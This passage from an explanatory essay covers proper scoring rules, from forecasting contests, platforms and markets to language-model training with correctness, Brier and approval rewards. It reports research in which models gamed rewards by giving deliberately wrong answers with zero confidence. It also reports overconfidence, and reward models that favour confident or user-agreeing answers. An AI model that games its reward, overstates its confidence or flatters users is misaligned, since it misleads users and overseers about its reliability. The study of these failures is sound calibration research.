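In a compromise borrowed from machine learning, the winner is still random, but each contestant's chance of winning rises smoothly with their total score, so no single forecast can have much effect on who wins. The number of questions needed again grows only with log n. The drawback is that a forecaster's best report may differ slightly from their belief, though the organiser can set a limit on the difference in advance.

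Organisers seem to dislike random winners. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method.

### Scoring against the best of the other forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues try to reduce the effect of luck without drawing lots. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, a forecaster says 6%, and the event happens. The Brier loss is 0.88, although the forecast was within one percentage point of the true chance. Their method, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), replaces the outcome with an estimate of the true chance. It uses the contest's outcomes to find the most accurate of the other contestants, then averages their forecasts on the question. The forecaster's loss is the squared distance from that average. If the average is 4%, the loss is 0.0004.

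They tested the method on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, using the 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. People's WOMAC scores on a random selection of questions predicted their Brier scores on ten other questions better than their Brier scores on the original selection did. The result was similar for 304 people in a government-funded competition.

This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently, but it doesn't show that contestants would be honest if they knew about it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, honesty can be an equilibrium when the organiser scores against the true probability, but they have no such proof for WOMAC. Under WOMAC, a forecaster who believes 70% but expects the best of the others to average 55% minimises their expected loss by saying 55%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this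 unlikely to matter, because the most accurate contestants will usually be well informed. But a contest has most to gain from people who know something the others don't, and those people would have an incentive to hide it under WOMAC.

### Sharing out the prize money

The organiser could also divide the prize money in proportion to scores. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that Metaculus considered this when it redesigned its tournaments, but found that everyone would get a very small share. Since March 2024, it has made each forecaster's share proportional to the square of their total peer score, and forecasters with a negative total get nothing. On past tournaments, this formula would have given the best forecaster an average of 21% of the money, down from 41% under the old formula, and the top ten 73%, up from 61%.

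Metaculus describes the new method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring the total rewards variation, but this matters less as the total grows. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% and everyone else says 60%. If she expects 600 points from thirty other questions, about 20 each, her best report is about 72%. If she expects 300 points from fifteen, it is about 75%. Both figures ignore her small effect on other people's shares. These distortions are much smaller than those in a contest with one winner.

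### Faults in real platforms

Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was using an improper score. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks and no chance afterwards, but the question stays open for a year unless the event happens. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole record. If it doesn't, they are only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who says r for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected loss of

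0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

This is lowest when r is 74%, so a forecaster who believes 10% does best by saying 74%.

The solution is to set the weight of each day in advance. Metaculus averages scores over the planned life of a question and counts any days after an early resolution as zero. This puzzles users who were right early and got a small score. Sempere and Lawsen report that Good Judgment raised the problem during IARPA's tournament, but the other participants voted against a change. The company's private platform for superforecasters used a proper score.

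Correct weights don't help if forecasters care when they receive their points. On another platform, CSET-Foretell, a top forecaster commented on a question about lawsuits against technology companies. He said that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, but that a "no" would probably take five years, by which time he expected not to care. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this kind of impatience makes any strictly proper score improper if an event can happen early. For example, a forecaster who values early points twice as much as late ones, and who believes there is a 10% chance of an early "yes" and otherwise a late "no", does best by forecasting 18%.

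Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in the records of 202 Metaculus forecasters. When the forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23% of the time if it had a fixed date, such as an election, but only 17% of the time if it could happen at any time before a deadline. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's two kinds of forecast.

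Impatience is a plausible explanation, but people may also be slow to lower their forecasts as a deadline approaches. That would produce the same pattern even if they didn't care when they received their points.

Reward schemes can also distort which questions people answer. If a site rewards the lowest average Brier score, a forecaster with an average of 0.16, like Boris, should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, because even forecasting the true chance gives an expected score above 0.16. If the site rewards total points instead, people can gain by answering everything and copying the crowd. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

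Contests and peer scores both reward forecasters for doing better than others, which gives them a reason to keep useful information to themselves. This is the hardest fault to fix. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the top ten Metaculus forecasters commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One of the ten said they had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was better for them not to share. Comments also take time to write, so these figures don't show how much people would have commented without the competition.

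Under a peer score, Dana still does best by reporting honestly, but she also benefits if Emil's forecast gets worse. A dishonest forecaster could go further and open fake accounts that make terrible forecasts, which would lower the average score that the site subtracts from their own.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group for the accuracy of its combined forecast, or adding the crowd's accuracy to each person's score. People would then gain by sharing what they know. But the organiser would have to pay these scores directly, and couldn't fix the total prize money in advance.

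### Betting against a price

A betting market also pays people for improving on what others think, with the price as the forecast to beat. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. Anyone who believes the chance of rain is above 60% expects to profit by buying it. If each person can buy only one contract, someone who believes 61% and someone who believes 95% will both buy one, so a bet of fixed size shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below the price.

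The size of a stake can reveal more. A Kelly bettor, named after the researcher John Kelly, chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. At a price of 60 cents, a Kelly bettor who believes the chance of rain is 70% spends 25% of their wealth on contracts. Their wealth is then multiplied by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, if it rains, and by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, if it stays dry.

The logarithm of this multiplier is ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 if it rains and ln 0.3 − ln 0.4 if it doesn't. In both cases it equals the bettor's log score minus the price's log score, as MacKay explains for bets against a bookmaker. As long as the bet is too small to move the price, the bettor can't change the price's log score, so they do best by betting according to their true belief. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely but bets as if it were 90% likely would spend 75% of their wealth on each bet. The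 logarithm of their wealth would then fall by 0.13 per bet on average, instead of rising by 0.02.

To infer a bettor's belief from a stake, an observer has to know the bettor's wealth and staking rule. Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, because overestimating one's advantage is costly. If the market probability is 60%, someone who believes 70% and stakes half the Kelly amount bets the same share of their wealth as a full Kelly bettor who believes 65%.

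The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule avoids this difficulty by asking traders for probabilities directly. The organiser posts an opening probability, and anyone can then change it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their number minus the score of the number they replaced. With log scores, a trader who raises the forecast chance of rain from 60% to 70% gains 0.15 if it rains and loses 0.29 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 0.02 from this move, and no other number would give them a higher expected gain.

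When the organiser adds up the payments, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the final score minus the opening one. If the opening forecast is 50%, the organiser can lose at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many people trade. But honest forecasting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for someone who trades once. A trader who can come back might move the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting it.

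### Markets and polls in a randomised test

The Good Judgment Project compared prediction markets with asking people directly for probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the results for more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two tournament seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people either to a market, where they traded with each other, or to a "prediction poll", where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Leaderboards ranked the traders by earnings and the poll forecasters by Brier score.

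In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the combined forecast for miscalibration. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

So a market combines opinions better than a plain average does, but an organiser can do more with stated probabilities. We can't tell from the experiment which group was more honest. Both groups competed for rank, so people in either could have had a reason to take risks their beliefs didn't justify.

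## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for correct or well-liked answers?

Developers rarely train language models with a proper scoring rule. To improve reasoning, they usually use a correctness reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, much like judging a tipster by strike rate. To make a model pleasant and helpful, they use an approval reward, which resembles rewarding a forecaster for pleasing an audience. It depends on how much people like an answer, or on a second model's prediction of how much they would like it.

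### Why confidence is free under a correctness reward

Suppose a model has to name the winner of an award, and on its evidence one candidate has a 70% chance and another has 30%. If a correct answer gets 1 point and a wrong answer gets 0, naming the first candidate gets 0.7 points on average, whatever confidence the model states. The same is true of a forecaster who is paid for hit rate.

There is also no penalty for guessing wrong. A model whose best candidate answer has a 2% chance of being correct scores 0.02 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". The researcher Mehul Damani says in MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) that the usual reward "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

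One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100. This discourages wild guesses, but an answer shows only that the model's confidence is above the threshold. When λ is 1, for example, a reader can't tell 55% confidence from 95%.

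A correctness reward does affect a language model's second kind of confidence, the probability it gives to each possible next piece of text. If the model names the first candidate in a share s of its rollouts, its average reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest when s is 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of producing that answer towards 100%, although the answer has only a 70% chance of being right.

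Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%.

### Adding a Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made confidence cost something. Their model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is

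reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 0.99 with a stated confidence of 90% and 0.75 with 50%. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% and −0.25 with 50%.

A model rewarded by the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a trained model this way, it soon began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

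The combined reward provably avoids this problem. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the correctness part of the reward averages p. When the model states its confidence honestly, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which leaves p². This rises with p, so an honest model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance gets an average reward of 0.49, while one with a 40% chance gets 0.16.

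The proof requires the reward for a correct answer to be large enough. If that reward were only 0.5, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being correct would earn 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. A reward of 1 is just enough with the Brier score, but no reward is enough with the log score, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. The table shows the average reward for an honest model.

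| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (known to be wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. With the log score, the model learned to answer "−1" with 0% confidence nearly every time. With the Brier score, it made real guesses, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

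The log score did much less harm on ordinary factual questions. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score, and the model didn't start giving deliberately wrong answers. Doing so would often have increased its reward, since more than half of its answers to questions like those in training were probably wrong. I suspect the model hardly ever tried it, because the guessing game's instructions offered "−1" as an answer, while the factual questions suggested nothing similar. Reward can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some rollouts.

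### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The factual questions came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two different paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another Alibaba model, on 20,000 of them. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The evidence therefore justified more confidence on some questions than on others.

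They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other tests it had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
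| Correctness plus Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the correctness reward, the model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37. It would have had the same ECE if it had claimed to be 100% sure every time, which is close to what it did. Its stated confidence also didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence.

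Isha Puri, who led the study with Damani, told MIT that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. This is true of the unfamiliar tests, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model got more questions right. The untrained model's stated confidence already averaged about 93%. The correctness reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the rise to nearly 100% must be a side effect of training, though nobody has shown exactly how it happens.

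The Brier reward changed this behaviour and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In one example from Damani and colleagues, the question was who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. Both trained models named the wrong person, but the one trained with the correctness reward gave its answer 100% confidence, while the one trained with the Brier reward gave 25%.

A forecaster can have a low ECE without discriminating, as Anna did with her forecasts of 50%. A model that was right 62.1% of the time could get a perfect ECE by always giving 62.1% as its confidence, and its average Brier score would be 0.235. The model trained with the Brier reward scored 0.21, so most of its improvement over the other model's 0.37 came from lowering its confidence overall. It discriminated better when some questions lacked the necessary paragraphs, where a right answer had an 80% chance of coming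 with higher confidence than a wrong one.

The averages for unfamiliar tests also hide large differences.

| Test | Accuracy with Brier reward | ECE with correctness reward | ECE with Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
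| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The model trained with the Brier reward was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where it was right about as often as on HotpotQA. It was much too confident on SimpleQA, where it was nearly always wrong, and not confident enough on CommonsenseQA, where it was nearly always right. It seems to have learned roughly how often it was right on HotpotQA, and then adjusted its confidence too little for easier and harder tests. The model trained with the correctness reward looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it claims to be 100% sure, which is nearly accurate on an easy test.

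Damani and colleagues also found that the model's confidence levels were sometimes inconsistent. When it gave several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its average confidence levels for those answers could add up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from the instruction to discuss doubts. Giving the correctness-trained model the same instruction lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of only 0.09 even when it skipped the discussion. The gain was smaller when training started from Qwen3-8B, where ECE was 0.23 with the Brier reward and 0.36 with the correctness reward.

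The Brier reward also improved calibration when Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Expected calibration error on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost the same.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under the combined reward, but a model might not reach it through training. Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions.

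Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but 90% confident on average, and is somewhat more confident when it is right. A training step that makes right answers more common will then also raise its average confidence, perhaps to 91%, although the model would need to become less confident to be calibrated.

This argument assumes that accuracy stays at 60%. If the same step raises accuracy to 64%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 27. A step that only replaces wrong answers with right ones can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, so the proof doesn't show that a more accurate model has to be worse calibrated.

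A single reward for the whole rollout can still reinforce a wrong answer, because it scores the answer and the stated confidence together. Suppose every rollout on a hard question is wrong, but one states a confidence of 10% and the others 90%. The first earns −0.01 and the others −0.81, so training reinforces everything in the first rollout, including its wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues propose a method called DCPO, which avoids this by using two rewards. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the other affects only the stated confidence. They compared it with other methods on five mathematics tests, starting from Qwen3-8B. All four models in the table had to state their confidence.

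| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness plus Brier reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the Brier reward improves calibration but lowers accuracy, and that DCPO avoids this tradeoff. How much accuracy drops, however, depends on the comparison. The correctness-trained model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer the questions, and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The Brier-trained model scored only about one point below the second figure. It did better than the correctness-trained model on three of the five tests and worse on the other two, both versions of a hard contest called AIME.

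The shape of the reward may explain the weaker results on hard problems. If p is the chance of a right answer, the correctness reward averages p and the combined reward averages p². Raising p from 0% to 10% therefore adds 0.10 to the average correctness reward but only 0.01 to the combined reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the combined reward. A model trained on the combined reward has less to gain from slight progress on problems it can hardly ever solve. However, each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the weaker results could also be due to chance.

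The evidence that adding a Brier score to the reward lowers accuracy is stronger for programming. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy was 32.0% with the correctness reward, 26.7% with the added Brier score and 31.4% with DCPO. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation from DCPO, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258.

Damani and colleagues had also tried separating the two rewards. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its discussion of doubts and its stated confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the combined reward. Separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy, but it doesn't always give better calibration than combining them.

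DCPO's confidence reward also has a theoretical flaw. It penalises the distance between the stated confidence and a target that combines whether the rollout was right with the share of all rollouts on that question that were right. Including the share makes the target less noisy. But if the two parts have equal weight and 70% of the rollouts are right, the target is 85% for a right rollout and 35% for a wrong one. Because the penalty is the plain distance, as in the linear score, a model that can't tell which rollouts are right minimises its expected penalty by stating the more common target, 85%, even though each rollout has a 70% chance of being right.

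### Why supervised training gives better calibration

Supervised training, the older method, shows a model questions with their correct answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. It usually maximises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is the log score. It therefore applies a strictly proper scoring rule to the model's internal probabilities, but not to any confidence it states in words.

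Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised training with a correctness reward on three sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and judging whether a message was safe, and the confidence was the probability the model gave to its final choice. These are the results for the largest model on CommonsenseQA:

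| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Correctness reward | 83.8% | 0.148 |

Supervised training gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every model on all four tests, and the correctness reward gave the highest accuracy in all but one case. The correctness reward also lowered ECE slightly, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this mostly to better accuracy. The models were already extremely overconfident and stayed that way.

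To find out why, they sampled 64 answers to each question from the models before training. In at least 94% of the samples, the model gave its final choice a probability above 99%, so reinforcement learning had almost no cautious answers to reinforce.

When the model's reasoning was replaced with reasoning that led to the opposite answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time and still gave it a probability close to 1. The probability the model gives its last word therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not the chance that the answer is right.

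The supervised models answered without writing out any reasoning, which could partly explain their better calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared different ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Supervised training lowered the average ECE on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while rewarding correct answers made the model's confidence less reliable. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised training afterwards can apparently repair much of the damage to calibration.

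### Paying for approval

People can't rate every rollout, so developers usually collect many human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the rollouts.

An approval reward can encourage a model to exaggerate its confidence even if the raters are conscientious. Suppose raters check 80% of answers and score those by the negative of the Brier score. They don't have time to check the other 20%, so they give those a score equal to the stated confidence. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of being right does best by saying 82.5%. If raters check 62.5% of answers or fewer, it does best by saying 100%.

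Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that training on human feedback tends to make models state too much confidence. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that such training could make a model better at convincing hurried human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still favour confident answers. They gave five reward models, most of them among the best available, pairs of answers that differed only in an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". An ideal reward model would prefer the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. All five preferred the plain version even when the answer was wrong. Adding the hedge to right answers also made the models less likely to prefer them to wrong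 answers, which reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

The reward models did contain some information about which answers to doubt. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The models then preferred plain answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers on questions where they hadn't.

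The tendency to agree with users who are wrong proved harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model otherwise answered correctly, the model switched to the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction couldn't fix this without also making the model less likely to agree with users who were right. Forecasters have much the same incentive to agree with an audience that likes hearing its own opinion.

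Fein and colleagues didn't train any models with these rewards, so their results show which answers the reward models would score highly, not how much training on those scores would change a model's calibration. Training on preferences can also make a model worse at detecting its own errors, even when the preferences have nothing to do with tone. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) tests direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. In this test, the better answers were the correct ones. When checking its work, the model detected 67.8% of its own errors before training and about 45% afterwards.

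People seem to respond to confidence much as the reward models do. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), people trusted a language model's answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 2026) found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's advice when it was confident, even if it was wrong.

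But the people in that study also found the system more useful when its confidence was well calibrated. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites another experiment in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty increased users' trust and satisfaction. These participants were using advice, not rating answers to train a model. A rater comparing two answers to one question can tell which sounds more certain, but needs a longer record to judge calibration, as a tipster's customers do.

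## Do proper scoring rules work as rewards for training models to forecast?

Real events can supply that longer record, and a scoring rule can turn it into a reward without anyone judging which answer sounds better. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19.

The events happen after the model's training text ends, and the model is given only news published before a chosen forecast date. Most researchers use events that are already over when they start training the model to forecast, so they don't have to wait to score the forecasts.

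### How leaked information can look like skill

A model can score well on past events without any forecasting skill if information about the outcomes reaches it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways this happens.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees this question in a 2025 test can deduce that the answer is no, because the organisers already know the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. For reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another could be answered without forecasting.

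Search results can reveal information from after the forecast date, even when the user limits the search to earlier pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got articles about American elections, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

A model's training data may also extend past the date its developer gives. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit.

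The order of training questions can also leak answers. If a model is trained on the result of an election before it gets a question about that election's primaries, the result can help it predict who won them. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on recent events and gets less practice at forecasting far ahead.

Questions that leak their answers inflate a model's test scores, and training on them can make the model worse at forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write forecasting questions from news articles, and found that over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions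 without leaks made forecasts better.

### Training on prediction-market questions

Turtel and colleagues started with a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. They picked a random forecast date for each question and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, or −1 if the answer contained no valid probability. In a second round they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news reports. They trained on each question only once, because repeated passes led the model to memorise outcomes.

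The test used 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last training question had closed. Another model, OpenAI's o3, checked the headlines for information from after the forecast date, and the researchers dropped any question it flagged.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with a version of GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
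| Trained with ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a training method that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average. Trained with ReMax, the model overtook o1, which was probably at least ten times its size, and closed about 40% of its original gap to the market price. Part of this improvement came from the extra questions and from combining seven answers. A single answer from a model trained on the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

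Turtel and colleagues then simulated bets. The simulation bought one "yes" share when a model's forecast was above the market price and one "no" share when it was below, paying an extra cent per bet for costs. The ReMax model made $52 on stakes of $433, a return of 12%, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the profit came from questions with a price between 40% and 60%. When the price was near 0% or 100%, the model's bets did no better than chance.

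A forecaster can make money in a market whose prices are more accurate than its own forecasts. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 62%, and the model says 90%. The price is much closer to the truth, but a share that costs 51 cents is worth 62 cents on average. The simulated profits were probably too high, though. Even the untrained model made a profit, including when it had to bet on every question, which suggests that some prices were out of date or that a real trader couldn't have bought at them.

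### Questions without a list of answers

A model that reasons badly still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, so training often reinforces the bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained mainly on open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025. They generated 52,183 questions from about 248,000 news articles. For each question, Qwen3-8B gave its best guess and its estimate of the chance that the guess was right. They named the trained model OpenForecaster-8B.

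They first tried the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. On hard questions, the model learned to answer "Unknown" in about 40% of its samples, with almost no confidence. This is consistent with the reward giving little for slight progress on hard problems.

Chandak and colleagues gave an extra point for a right answer. Raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% then adds 0.11 to an honest model's average reward, instead of 0.01. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, a model still gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. On 207 validation questions, the new reward produced more right answers than Damani's, and the Brier-based score was equally good.

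Another model, trained with only a correctness reward, got a negative Brier-based score, which is lower than it would have got by stating 0% confidence in every answer. The questions and the starting model were the same, so this is direct evidence that the confidence term matters in forecasting.

The final test had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that hadn't supplied any training questions. OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier-based score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model about fifteen times its size. OpenForecaster-8B's calibration also improved on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA (advanced science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam).

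Training only on open questions didn't improve the model's performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 of those to the final training set.

### Better research or better training?

Mantic, a forecasting start-up, trained the larger gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" It reported the results in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest article for Thinking Machines. Research agents first gathered and summarised information on each question. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might next happen, and a program converted them into a probability. The reward was again based on the Brier score.

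Mantic measured the results with a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These averages correspond to typically giving the actual outcome a probability of about 65% before training and about 69% after. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

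Without Mantic's research and tools, the same model gained only 3 points from training and never scored as high as the untrained model did with them. Better information therefore helped more than training did, though the two worked best together. The best mix of five forecasts on these questions used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The comparison with other companies' models may have favored Mantic's model, because its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model could therefore have picked up facts about later events during training, which is the leak Paleka and colleagues warned about. The other models' knowledge ended before the tournament, so they didn't have that advantage.

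Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for a similar experiment, avoids the overlap by training on events that closed before October 20, 2025 and testing on events that first appeared on or after that date. Training on 1,024 questions with a Brier reward reduced Qwen3.8-27B's average Brier loss from 0.200 to 0.171 and GLM-5.3's from 0.205 to 0.153. Always forecasting the training set's share of "yes" outcomes gives a loss of 0.229. Three quarters of the way through training, Qwen's loss had climbed back to 0.193, but sixteen steps later it was 0.171 again. With only 256 test questions, small differences between two trained models mean little.

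### Finding evidence and reporting it

In all of these experiments the model received its news from a separate search. AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues, trains the model to search for itself. It was published in October 2026, started from GLM-4.5-Air and used a Brier reward. Many of its questions have more than two possible outcomes, so its Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, which gives higher numbers than scoring a single outcome would. On 230 later events, spreading the probability equally over the options gives a score of 0.771. Training lowered the model's score on these events from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

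To measure how much of the improvement came from better searching, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training. They then asked several models to forecast from each collection without searching further. Every model did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So roughly four fifths of the improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

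Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. A model trained this way scored 0.626, compared with 0.668 for one trained on a single date per event. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Using several dates provides almost four times as many forecasting tasks from the same events, which may explain much of the benefit.

Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster method. The training worsened the model's score on the same 230 events, to 0.765, but helped on a second test. During training, the model had learned from articles selected for it. When it had to search for itself, it made about eight searches and other tool calls per forecast instead of twelve. The method wasn't designed for this setting, but the result shows that rewarding good reports can leave a model worse at finding evidence.

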